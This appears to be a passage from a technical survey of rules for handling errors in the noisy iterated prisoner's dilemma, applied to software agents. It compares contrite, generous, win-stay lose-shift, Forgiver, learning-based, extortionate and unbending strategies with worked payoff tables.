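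If every error is a misreading, contrite tit for tat is the same rule as tit for tat. A contrite player acts differently only when it knows that it has defected without cause, and a player that always makes its intended move never knows this. Two contrite players therefore average 2.25 in a very long game. The table compares the two remedies, and its last column shows the results without errors.

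| Rule | With a copy, 1% execution errors | With a copy, 10% execution errors | With a copy, 1% perception errors | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.74 | 2.98 | 0.67 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2.98 | 2.81 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

Most agents will face both kinds of error. Let m be the fraction of errors that are misreadings, and suppose that errors are rare and affect cooperation and defection equally. In a long game between two contrite players, the shares of mutual cooperation, alternating defection and mutual defection are in the ratio 1 : 2m : m². Both players therefore cooperate in 1/(1 + m)² of rounds, which is 83% if one error in ten is a misreading and 44% if half are. Making all errors rarer does not improve these shares, because the same errors that break cooperation are needed to restore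 it.

Two contrite agents end up in permanent mutual defection if every move is carried out as intended but messages can get lost, so that cooperation may look like defection but never the reverse. For example, when a tool call fails silently, the sender sees no reason to accept the punishment that follows.

Contrition therefore suits agents that share a record of what each did. A transaction log that both sides can read, or a receipt for every forecast delivered, makes a silent failure visible, and the three steps then restore cooperation. Free-text messages that the two agents may interpret differently provide no such record. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) likewise treats standing as public information that contrite tit for tat requires.

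Contrition also requires a shared record that neither side can alter. If an opponent can falsify the record to show that the contrite agent defected, and the agent trusts the record over its own memory, the agent will accept punishment for something it did not do. An opponent that falsified every entry could defect in every round and keep its good standing, earning 5 a round while the contrite agent earned 0.

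Where some misreadings are unavoidable, a developer could combine contrition with forgiveness. At a 1% rate of perception errors, a contrite player that also forgives 10% of the other player's offences would average about 2.92 points a round with its own copy, compared with 2.25 without forgiveness. It would lose 0.1 points a round to a constant defector, the same as generous tit for tat.

Other rules don't require players to agree on each other's standing. Yi and colleagues propose one in which a player changes its behaviour only after its own error, which it can detect from the last two rounds. Boerlijst and colleagues describe another, Prudent Pavlov, in which a player tracks the reasons for only its own defections. After a misreading, two Prudent Pavlov players both defect for two rounds and then resume cooperation, but a player that always defects can exploit the rule in one round out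 of three.

### Partners that are not contrite

How well contrition works also depends on how the other players handle mistakes. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov), which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a poor one. They used tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulation, in which a rule's share of the population rises or falls with its score. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had adapted, contrite tit for tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

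How well contrition works depends heavily on the other player, as in a match against tit for tat, which has no way of handling errors. If the contrite player defects by mistake, it accepts one retaliation and both return to cooperation. If the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the contrite player punishes it, the tit-for-tat player copies that punishment, and the two begin to take turns defecting. With rare execution errors, the pair spends four-ninths of a long game in mutual cooperation, four-ninths alternating and one-ninth in mutual defection, for an average payoff of about 2.56 per round. A generous player with q = 1/3 earns 2.92 against tit for tat at ε = 1%, because it can end the alternation no matter who started it.

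*Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (Axelrod, 1996) describes software that runs all 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament with an adjustable amount of noise. These programs are not adapted to noise, because they were written for play without errors. In an ecological simulation, by contrast, rules that handle errors badly become less common, so the surviving rules increasingly meet opponents that handle errors well. A rule can therefore do poorly in a single tournament but well later in the simulation.

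Two rules that each correct errors when playing against themselves may not do so when playing each other. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated average scores in very long games with rare execution errors. Two contrite players earn close to 3 a round, as do two win-stay, lose-shift players, but a contrite player and a win-stay, lose-shift player each earn only 2.33 against each other. Contrite tit for tat and Remorse earn about 2.71 against each other. Remorse uses the same standings but cooperates only if it is in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the last round. Two firms that each choose a sound error-correcting rule for their agents may therefore lose much of the benefit unless they choose the same rule.

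### Simulated populations

According to Boerlijst and colleagues, Sugden had shown that contrite tit for tat is evolutionarily stable under execution errors, meaning that once it is common, it does better than any rare newcomer. To test whether it could also become common, they simulated very large populations in which every player initially always defected. New strategies appeared at random, each with its own probabilities of cooperating for every combination of moves and standings, and spread if they scored above average. The games were very long, and 0.1% of moves were execution errors.

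The researchers ran 100 simulations for each of two values of the temptation payoff, keeping the other payoffs at 3, 1 and 0. The counts include strategies that behave almost like the named rule.

| Rule that took over | T = 5.5 | T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat | 79 | 71 |
| Remorse | 21 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 20 |
| Weakling, which cooperates only in bad standing | 0 | 9 |

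Contrite tit for tat was also the main outcome at T = 5. When players took turns to move, with payoffs adjusted to match, every simulation ended with contrite tit for tat or a similar strategy. This is encouraging for agents that exchange messages one at a time, since ordinary tit for tat does especially badly when moves alternate.

Contrite tit for tat's large share of wins partly reflects the set of strategies the simulation allowed. Boerlijst and colleagues attribute its lead over Remorse to its many near-copies, which do about as well as the original. Neither rule has an advantage in a direct contest. More importantly, every player in these simulations knew everyone's standing without error. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that contrite tit for tat cannot persist once players also make mistakes in perception.

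Hilbe argues against relying on the rule in the 2009 paper *Contrition does not ensure cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. The simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues also give some reason for caution, even without perception errors. Always defect is evolutionarily stable in their model too, and new strategies displaced it partly because they arrived in small groups whose members also played one another. A single contrite agent among constant defectors would have no one to cooperate with.

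In another Delft seminar paper, *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, Gevers tested the rule in a setting where agents with poor scores could die. Agents on a grid played their neighbours, gained or lost energy according to their payoffs, and used up some energy each round to stay alive. They died if their energy ran out and could reproduce if they had enough. The starting population mixed nine rules, including always cooperate, always defect, random play and tit for tat. Gevers then replaced tit for tat with either a contrite version or a generous version that forgave 10% or 60% of defections, and varied the rate of execution errors from 0 to 10%.

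When the cost of living was zero, all four versions did about equally well, even with frequent errors. In very harsh conditions, the most forgiving rules (always cooperate, tit for two tats and the version that forgave 60%) did best at low error rates. Above an error rate of about 5%, contrite tit for tat did best. Gevers suggests that contrition works better against defectors, while generous rules depend more on the presence of other cooperators.

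This result seems to conflict with Wu and Axelrod's, since most of the nine rules had not adapted to noise and generosity should have had the advantage. The grid layout may explain the difference. Offspring appeared next to their parents, so a successful rule increasingly met its own copies, and contrition works best between copies. The contrite version and the version that forgave 60% also never shared a grid, so Gevers could compare them only across separate simulations.

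## Rules that correct errors by reading the last outcome or a longer record

Contrite tit for tat works only while both players agree on who is in good standing. Win-stay, lose-shift does not require this agreement, because each player considers only the last round. Under other rules, a player keeps a longer record of the opponent's behaviour and uses it to judge whether a defection was an accident.

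### Win-stay, lose-shift

A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. In memory-one notation the rule is (1, 0, 0, 1), so the player cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the rule well known in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), where they reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

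Suppose the two purchasing agents both use the rule, and A's tool call fails in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | |
| 2 | D | C | 5, 0 | A's call fails |
| 3 | D | D | 1, 1 | A stays after 5, B switches after 0 |
| 4 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both switch after 1 |

Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover as fast as two contrite players but lose more points in total. Over rounds 2 and 3, A earns 6 points, as it would have without the error, and B earns 1 instead of 6. Two contrite players would have lost one point each. In a very long game with a 1% rate of execution errors, two win-stay, lose-shift players average 2.95 points a round, compared with 2.98 for two contrite players. At a 10% error rate, the averages are 2.60 and 2.81.

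The extra loss comes with protection against misreadings. If A mistakes B's cooperation for a defection in round 2, A defects in round 3, both defect in round 4, and both cooperate again in round 5. With a 1% rate of perception errors, the pair averages 2.95, whereas two contrite players average 2.25. *The Social Life of Automata* (Sigmund, 1998) draws the same contrast between the two rules.

Win-stay, lose-shift works less well with other partners. After one error against a tit-for-tat player, the two enter a three-round cycle in which each earns 5, 1 and 0 points in some order. Over a long game they average 2.25 points per round, no better than two tit-for-tat players. This may partly explain why Wu and Axelrod found that the rule was not robust among programs written by other people.

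A win-stay, lose-shift player that accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 and therefore keeps defecting until another error occurs. If errors are rare, it averages 4 a round over a long game and the cooperator averages 1.5. Nowak and Sigmund count this as a strength, because it stops unconditional cooperators from spreading among win-stay, lose-shift players and then attracting defectors. A developer might object that after one failed tool call, the agent would keep withholding forecasts from a partner that had done nothing wrong.

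### Against a constant defector

A win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates every other round against an opponent that always defects. It earns 0 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, so it averages 0.5 a round, half of what tit for tat would earn. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3.

Sigmund's condition for a population of win-stay, lose-shift players to resist defectors in very long games is

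2R > T + P.

The left side is a player's total payoff from two rounds of mutual cooperation, and the right side is a defector's total over two rounds. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides equal 6, so these payoffs lie on the boundary.

A single defection against a win-stay, lose-shift player gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in the next round, when both players defect. The next round happens only with probability δ, so defecting pays unless 2 ≤ 2δ, which requires a game that never ends. Errors also favour the defector. At an error rate of ε = 1%, a constant defector averages 2.99 points per round against a win-stay, lose-shift player, slightly more than the 2.95 that two such players each average against one another.

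A somewhat lower T makes the rule much safer. If T were 4 instead of 5, a player who defected would gain 1 and still lose 2 in the next round, so the rule would deter defection whenever δ is at least 1/2. In games where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, Sigmund's condition becomes b > 2c. The condition also fits the simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues, in which win-stay, lose-shift sometimes took over at T = 3.5 but never at T = 5.5.

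In *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) found a similar threshold in finite populations with errors. Selection favoured always defecting below a critical benefit of cooperation and win-stay, lose-shift above it. It never favoured tit for tat, but that strategy's presence in the population lowered the threshold. Sigmund's explanation is that win-stay, lose-shift cannot spread among defectors, who exploit it every second round, until a stricter rule such as tit for tat has displaced them.

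### When players take turns

The recovery in the table above depends on both agents moving at the same time. Agents that exchange messages usually take turns, and win-stay, lose-shift then fails. After one accidental defection, two players using the rule each cooperate only once in every three moves until another error restores steady cooperation.

*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies a rule, Forgiver, that does recover in this setting. Forgiver cooperates as long as the other player does. It answers a defection with a single defection and then cooperates again, whatever the other player did in the meantime. In the next example, A moves first in each round and does not notice that its call has failed.

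| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | D (failed call) | D |
| 3 | D | C |
| 4 | C | C |

B punishes A once in round 2. This looks unprovoked to A, so A defects once in round 3, and then both cooperate. If A had noticed its own mistake, cooperation would have resumed in round 3.

Zagorsky and colleagues compared all 26 deterministic rules that need at most two internal states. In games of 100 rounds with b = 3 and c = 1, two players who always cooperated without error would earn 200 points each. With a 5% error rate, two Forgiver players averaged 174.8 points each, two win-stay, lose-shift players 106.5 and two tit-for-tat players 104.5. The researchers then simulated replicator dynamics from 10,000 random starting mixtures. In 77% of these simulations, the population settled into a cooperative mixture that was about 83% Forgiver. The rest ended with grim trigger or always defect.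 At b = 2, only 33% of the starting mixtures led to the cooperative outcome.

A constant defector exploits Forgiver every second round, just as it exploits win-stay, lose-shift. In these games, it earned 148 points from Forgiver but only 25 from tit for tat. In very long games, defectors cannot invade a population of Forgiver players if b/c is greater than 2 when errors are rare, or about 2.3 when the error rate is 5%.

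Forgiver no longer corrects errors when the players move simultaneously. Its memory-one form is (1, 0, 1, 1), which differs from win-stay, lose-shift only in cooperating after exploiting the other player. Suppose A defects by accident. In the next round, A cooperates while B retaliates, and in the round after that they swap roles. They keep taking turns exploiting each other until a second error ends the pattern. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, calculate that two Forgiver players cooperate three-quarters of the time when errors are rare, compared with half for tit for tat and nearly always for win-stay, lose-shift. The Forgiver players' average payoff is 2.75 a round.

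The difference arises because, when players alternate, B's punishment arrives before A returns to cooperation. When they move together, A cooperates in the same round that B punishes, so A then has a new defection to answer. The table shows how two copies of each rule play after one accidental defection, until another error occurs.

| Rule | Simultaneous moves | Alternating moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | The players take turns defecting | Both keep defecting |
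| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperation returns after one round of mutual defection | Each player cooperates once in three moves |
| Forgiver | The players take turns defecting | Cooperation returns within three rounds |

A developer choosing between these rules therefore has to know whether the agents will act at the same time, as with sealed bids, or at different times, as in a negotiation by message. A rule's performance in one setting is weak evidence of how it will perform in the other.

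Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022) proved more generally, in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, that when moves alternate and players make errors, no deterministic memory-one rule can sustain full cooperation while leaving the other player no reason to deviate. Forgiver gives the other player a reason to deviate because it is slightly too forgiving. In the games Zagorsky and colleagues analysed, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players both earned a little more against Forgiver (177 and 178 points) than Forgiver earned against itself.

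The rules that pass always cooperate after the other player cooperates, and choose at random after mutual defection. They range from generous tit for tat to a stochastic version of Forgiver, which never cooperates immediately after the other player has exploited it. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 2% error rate, this version of Forgiver cooperates about 65% of the time after mutual defection, so it cooperates with a constant defector in about 40% of rounds. The figure is 50% for Forgiver and 65% for the most generous safe version of tit for tat. Park and colleagues found that similar rules evolved in simulations where the order of moves was irregular, as it often is between software agents. Generous tit for tat also sustains cooperation when moves are simultaneous, so it is the safer choice if the timing is unknown.

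### Using a longer record

A rule that uses a few more rounds of history can recover quickly from errors and still resist defectors. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search of all 2^64 deterministic rules based on the last three rounds. About seven trillion of them, or one in 2.6 million, restore cooperation with their own copies after rare errors and never let an opponent outscore them in the long run. The best of these rules most commonly recover the way contrite tit for tat does, with the player who made the error accepting one retaliation. These rules still react to a fixed pattern of recent moves and do not estimate whether a particular defection was deliberate.

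Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, designed a program that does. Their Derived Belief Strategy relies on the fact that most programs in these tournaments behave predictably, so a sudden departure from an established pattern is probably an accident. It works as follows:

1. Begin by assuming that the opponent plays tit for tat.
2. Record how the opponent responds to each of the four possible outcomes of a round. If it has responded to an outcome in the same way several times running, treat that response as a firm rule. Otherwise, estimate its chance of cooperating from past responses, with more weight on recent ones.
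3. If the opponent breaks a firm rule, assume that the move was an accident. Keep the rule, and count the violation. Reset the count to zero as soon as the opponent follows the rule again.
4. If the count exceeds a threshold, which was four in the most successful version, conclude that the opponent has changed its strategy. Start learning new rules, and use the old ones only until the opponent's behaviour contradicts them.
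5. Choose the move that leads to the highest expected score over about the next 60 rounds, assuming that the model of the opponent is correct and will not change.

Suppose B has answered mutual cooperation with cooperation for twenty rounds, and then its forecast fails to arrive. A tit-for-tat agent would retaliate. An agent using the Derived Belief Strategy counts one violation and cooperates again, because cooperation is still the best reply according to its model of B. The incident has no further effect if B's later moves fit the old pattern, but if B has really started defecting, the agent loses points for several rounds before it responds.

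The high threshold is meant for games with frequent errors. Au and Nau calculate that with 10% noise and 200 rounds, there is an 84% chance that errors will affect at least two consecutive moves by a player, a 16% chance of three and a 2% chance of four. A rule that stopped cooperating after two unexpected moves would often do so with a cooperative partner.

The program's code is fixed, but its behaviour depends on what it learns in each match. If the record shows that an opponent does not respond to defections, step 5 recommends defecting, so the program is not committed to cooperation.

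### The 2005 competition and later tests

Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in the noisy category of the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma competition. The field had 165 programs, each game lasted 200 rounds, and each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. Programs got no notice when an error changed a move, even one of their own, so contrition was of little use.

| Program | Rank | Average score per game | Per round |
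|---|---|---|---|
| BWIN | 1 | 433.8 | 2.17 |
| IMM01 | 2 | 414.1 | 2.07 |
| Derived Belief Strategy (best version) | 3 | 408.0 | 2.04 |
| Tit for two tats | 30 | 388.4 | 1.94 |
| Tit for tat | 33 | 388.2 | 1.94 |

Both programs that ranked higher led teams of 20 entries. The other 19 entries on each team identified their leader through an opening sequence of moves and then cooperated while it defected. The teams' average scores were only 379.9 and 351.7. Au and Nau calculate that their program would have won if teams had been limited to ten entries.

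Seven of the nine versions finished in the top ten, so the result did not depend on one setting. Another entry from the same team also learned the opponent's behaviour but lacked the step that sets suspected accidents aside. It came around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two, which suggests that this step explains much of the difference in rank. Part of the versions' lead may also have come from playing one another, since most of them cooperated among themselves.

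Against the 105 programs that did not belong to a team, the Derived Belief Strategy reached mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, almost the same as tit for two tats (55%) and far more than tit for tat (33%). It was also exploited less often, cooperating while its opponent defected in 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for the other two.

The strategy has also done well in larger tournaments. For *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues ran tournaments among 176 strategies, many of which they had trained by machine learning. The Derived Belief Strategy came first when 5% of moves were flipped and twelfth, behind eleven trained strategies, when there were no errors.

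Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested it against 239 strategies and found it the strongest existing strategy at error rates from 1% to 10%. Hutter's own program did better. It starts with a forgiving form of tit for tat and switches to the best reply once it has a good enough model of the opponent. But Hutter warns that a tournament does not show what happens when other parties analyse a strategy and adjust to it.

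### Defections disguised as accidents

Au and Nau point out one such adjustment, a "hypocrite" that plays tit for tat most of the time but occasionally defects on purpose. The Derived Belief Strategy cannot tell these defections from noise. Each time one goes unpunished, the hypocrite gains 2 points and its partner loses 3. If it defects deliberately in 10% of rounds, it gains an average of 0.2 points a round and its partner loses 0.3. The violation count offers little protection because it returns to zero whenever the opponent conforms. It therefore limits only consecutive defections, and a hypocrite can space its defections out.

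The forgiving part of Hutter's program, called Longterm TFT, counts how often in total the opponent has defected after the program cooperated. It compares this count with the number of accidents expected at the known error rate, ε. After N rounds of the program's own cooperation, the expected number is εN, with a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)N). The program cooperates unconditionally while the count is less than two standard deviations above the expected number, and otherwise plays ordinary tit for tat. If the standard deviation is below one, the program uses one instead.

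The table shows roughly how many extra defections an opponent can make before the program stops forgiving, if the opponent also makes the expected number of errors.

| Rounds of cooperation | Extra defections, ε = 1% | Extra defections, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 (2% of rounds) | 6 (6%) |
| 1,000 | 6 (0.6%) | 19 (1.9%) |
| 10,000 | 20 (0.2%) | 60 (0.6%) |

The number of free defections grows with the square root of the game's length, so their share of rounds shrinks towards zero. At ε = 10%, an opponent that used all of them over 1,000 rounds would gain only about 0.04 points a round.

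This protection depends on knowing the opponent's true error rate. If the program assumes a rate of 10% and the opponent never makes errors, the opponent can deliberately defect in a tenth of rounds for as long as the game lasts. Hutter suggests that a player who does not know the error rate should estimate it by comparing its own intended and actual moves. That works when both players are equally reliable. An agent with unreliable tools would overestimate the error rate of a more reliable opponent and forgive too much.

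## What an opponent can take from a known rule

An opponent that knows an agent's fixed rule can calculate the best reply to it, whether it read the code or inferred the rule from earlier games. An opponent that learns by trial and error, such as a language model in training, can reach the same reply without knowing the rule.

### Calculating the best reply

An opponent facing a memory-one rule only has to choose a move for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. That gives 16 deterministic plans, and the best of them does as well as any strategy could. Press and Dyson (2012) prove in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that for any longer-memory strategy played against a memory-one rule, some memory-one strategy would produce the same scores. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) relies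 on this result to focus on memory-one strategies.

The table gives average payoffs in very long games without errors. The last column gives the rule's payoff against an opponent that tries only to minimize it.

| Rule | Opponent's best reply | Opponent's payoff | Rule's payoff | Rule's lowest possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tit for tat | Always cooperate | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
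| Generous tit for tat, q = 0.30 | Always cooperate | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.70 |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 0.36 | Defect every other round | 3.04 | 2.14 | 0.64 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Always cooperate or always defect | 3.00 | 3.00 or 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two generous rules have values of q on either side of the 1/3 limit. Moving from the lower value to the higher one gains the opponent only 0.04 points a round but lowers the rule's own score by 0.86. The incentive to cooperate is also weak just below the limit. At q = 0.30, defecting every other round would earn the opponent 2.95, only slightly less than constant cooperation would, so an opponent that estimates its payoffs from a short record could easily choose the wrong plan. This is another reason to set q well below 1/3. Above q = 0.6, constant defection becomes the best reply. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the two best replies tie only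 if the game never ends.

A rule can be harmed by earning less than its opponent, or by earning less than the 1 point a round that mutual defection would have given. With these payoffs, the two players together earn at least 2 points a round, so a rule that averages less than 1 also earns less than its opponent. But a rule can earn less than its opponent and still average more than 1. At q = 0.36, for example, generous tit for tat earns 0.90 less than its opponent but more than twice the mutual-defection payoff. Always defect never earns less than its opponent, yet it gets only about 1 a round from tit for tat. For a user who cares about profit, the rule's own payoff therefore matters more than the gap.

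Exploitation is harder when an exploiter must use one reply against several different rules. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) shows how to find the best memory-one reply to a group of opponents, and finds that remembering only one round limits performance against such a group. An exploiter that can identify each opponent avoids this limit by using a separate reply for each.

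### Enforcing an unequal split

Press and Dyson showed that a player can also use a fixed rule to exploit others. Their zero-determinant strategies are memory-one rules that force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does.

A short derivation in Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, shows why this is possible. Let a player cooperate with probabilities p1, p2, p3 and p4 after CC, CD, DC and DD, and let v1 to v4 be the long-run shares of those outcomes. The player cooperates in a share v1 + v2 of rounds. Its rule also generates this share from the previous round's outcomes, as p1v1 + p2v2 + p3v3 + p4v4. The two expressions must be equal, so

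(p1 − 1)v1 + (p2 − 1)v2 + p3v3 + p4v4 = 0.

The opponent can change the shares, but it cannot break this equation. The player now chooses its probabilities so that each coefficient equals φ[(own payoff − 1) − χ(opponent's payoff − 1)] for that outcome. The equation then says that this quantity averages zero over the game. If the player averages s and its opponent averages s', it follows that

s − 1 = χ(s' − 1).

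The player's gain over mutual defection is therefore χ times its opponent's gain. Press and Dyson call χ the extortion factor. The constant φ keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1 and does not affect the relation. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rule is

(1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0).

With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the formula gives tit for tat, which enforces equal payoffs. With χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, it gives the extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Against an unconditional cooperator, this strategy cooperates in 64% of rounds and earns 3.73 a round, while the cooperator earns 1.91. Against a constant defector, it soon stops cooperating, and both players then earn 1 a round.

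Other zero-determinant strategies can fix the opponent's average payoff at any value between 1 and 3. For example, an opponent of (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) averages 2 whatever it does. No player can fix its own payoff in this way.

### Why an adaptive player concedes

An adaptive player facing a fixed extortioner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's payoff by χ times as much. Its best reply is to cooperate unconditionally. Press and Dyson simulated a player that changed its strategy in small steps that each increased its payoff, against an extortioner with χ = 5. All ten runs they plot ended at the extortioner's maximum, where the extortioner receives 3.94 and the adaptive player 1.59. They did not prove that every learning path ends there, but they did prove that an opponent cannot escape the extortion by changing its strategy from one move to the next.

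The result changes if the extortioner might reconsider. Press and Dyson compare this case to an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Refusing to cooperate may then persuade the extortioner to lower χ. If the extortioner will not revise its rule, refusal only hurts both players.

Experiments with people fit this distinction. Hilbe and colleagues describe one in which extortionate programs outscored their human opponents in every game, but generous programs earned more on average. Participants became more cooperative over time only when they played generous programs. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite ranking in longer games where participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs in those games averaged more than the payoff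 for mutual cooperation. An opponent's belief that the rule will not change may therefore matter as much as the rule itself.

### Rules that make extortion unprofitable

When a cooperative rule is fixed, the extortioner can be the one that has to adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a fixed rule "unbending" if raising χ lowers an extortioner's payoff against it. An extortioner facing such a rule therefore earns the most by lowering χ towards 1, an equal split.

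One such rule is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), a close relative of generous tit for tat. After its opponent defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it had cooperated and 1/4 if it had also defected. It is itself a zero-determinant strategy, and it keeps its own shortfall from 3 at twice its opponent's. When it meets an extortioner, each side enforces its own relation between the two payoffs, and only one pair of payoffs satisfies both.

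| χ | Extortioner against always cooperate | Always cooperate | Extortioner against the unbending rule | Unbending rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

An unbending rule earns less than an extortioner that never changes, and less than it would have earned by conceding. Against an extortioner with χ = 3, conceding earns 1.91, while refusing earns 1.40 if the extortioner never changes and 3 once it has adapted. Leaving aside the time adaptation takes, refusing is better on average if about a third or more of extortioners would adapt.

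Some rules that resist simple defectors respond less well to extortion. Tit for tat holds every extortioner with χ above 1 to a payoff of 1, but it also earns only 1. An extortioner that lowers χ slightly still earns 1, so it has no incentive to move gradually towards fairness. Against win-stay, lose-shift, an extortioner earns more by demanding more. With the standard payoffs, it earns about 2 when χ is close to 1, 2.36 at χ = 3 and up to 2.67 for very large χ.

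Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending if T + S < 2P, meaning that players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by both defecting. It then outscores every extortioner, although both earn less than they would from mutual defection. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) also lists it as unbending under this condition.

Chen and Fu tested opponents that could learn more than the choice of χ. The learner adjusted how likely it was to cooperate after the other player cooperated and how likely it was to cooperate after the other player defected. In the game they played, cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 4. Against unbending zero-determinant rules, the learner always learned to answer cooperation with cooperation. Against some other unbending rules, it could end up always defecting, depending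 on its initial chances of cooperating.

Fixing a rule can be a weakness or a form of commitment. It is a weakness when the agent always cooperates, because an opponent can then make the highest demand possible, but a firm rule can also leave the opponent to do the adapting. Hilbe and colleagues describe a similar effect between two populations, such as hosts and their symbionts. Extortion can emerge in whichever population adapts more slowly, because the faster one learns to accommodate it.

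Chen and Fu acknowledge that people may fail to recognise extortion, or may stop resisting it because conceding gives them a higher payoff. A hardcoded agent avoids both problems because it follows the same rule with everyone and cannot give up. But its commitment influences only opponents that notice it and respond.

### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues define two kinds of rule, partners and rivals, by properties that must hold against every possible opponent. A partner is never the first to defect, and whenever it earns less than R, its opponent also earns less than R. An opponent that wants the highest payoff therefore has to cooperate fully with a partner. A rival, which they call a competitive strategy, never earns less than its opponent.

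For the standard payoffs, a memory-one rule that starts by cooperating and continues after mutual cooperation is a partner exactly when

p2 + p4 < 2 − 1/δ and 3p2 + 2p3 < 5 − 2/δ.

The first condition deters constant defection, and the second deters an opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues prove that if a rule keeps the payoffs of both these opponents below R, it does the same for any opponent that departs from full cooperation. A developer therefore needs to test a memory-one rule against only these two opponents to check whether any opponent can exploit it.

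In very long games, a memory-one rule is a rival exactly when p4 = 0 (it never cooperates after mutual defection) and p2 + p3 ≤ 1. In shorter games it must also defect in the first round, because otherwise an opponent could gain an advantage in that round and keep it.

Extortioners and always defect are rivals but not partners. Generous tit for tat is a partner when q is below its limit, but not a rival. In a very long game without errors, tit for tat is both. Win-stay, lose-shift is neither with the standard payoffs.

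A rival also limits an opponent to an average of at most 3 per round, because the two players' payoffs never add up to more than 6 in a round and the opponent cannot take more than half. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* calls a rule that is both partner and rival a "friendly rival".

### Recovering without being outscored

Errors make it difficult for a memory-one rule to have both properties. Suppose two copies of a memory-one rival are cooperating when one defects by accident. In the next round, that player cooperates with probability p3 and the other with probability p2. The chance that both cooperate is p2p3, and the chance that both defect is (1 − p2)(1 − p3). Because p2 + p3 cannot exceed 1, mutual defection is at least as likely as mutual cooperation. Once both have defected, they keep defecting until another error, because p4 = 0. If execution errors are rare,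 the pair therefore spends at most half of a long game in mutual cooperation.

A second round of memory solves this problem. Yi and colleagues searched all 65,536 deterministic rules based on the last two rounds for those that met three requirements. The rule had to cooperate with its own copy when errors were rare, avoid repeated exploitation by any opponent, and earn more than an unconditional cooperator when playing against one. No deterministic memory-one rule met all three, and only four memory-two rules did. Requiring recovery when both players slip at once left a single rule, which combines tit for tat with its opposite:

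1. Normally play tit for tat.
2. After defecting by mistake, do the opposite of the other player's last move.
3. Return to tit for tat once both players have cooperated, or once the other player has defected twice in a row while you cooperated.

If both purchasing agents use this rule and A's call fails in round 2, they play as follows.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
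| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | |
| 2 | D | C | 5, 0 | A's call fails |
| 3 | D | D | 1, 1 | A does the opposite of C, B copies D |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 | A does the opposite of D, B copies D |
| 5 | C | C | 3, 3 | A does the opposite of D, B copies C |

Each agent loses three points over rounds 2 to 4, while a contrite player loses one. Recovery also takes longer, which leaves more time for a second error to interrupt it. At an error rate of 1%, two copies average about 2.9 points a round, slightly less than two copies of contrite tit for tat, generous tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift.

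An opponent gains nothing from knowing the rule. Only the player's own mistake can start the recovery sequence, so an opponent cannot trigger it to get undeserved cooperation. The player follows tit for tat at all other times. Yi and colleagues conclude that a player can safely announce the rule in advance.

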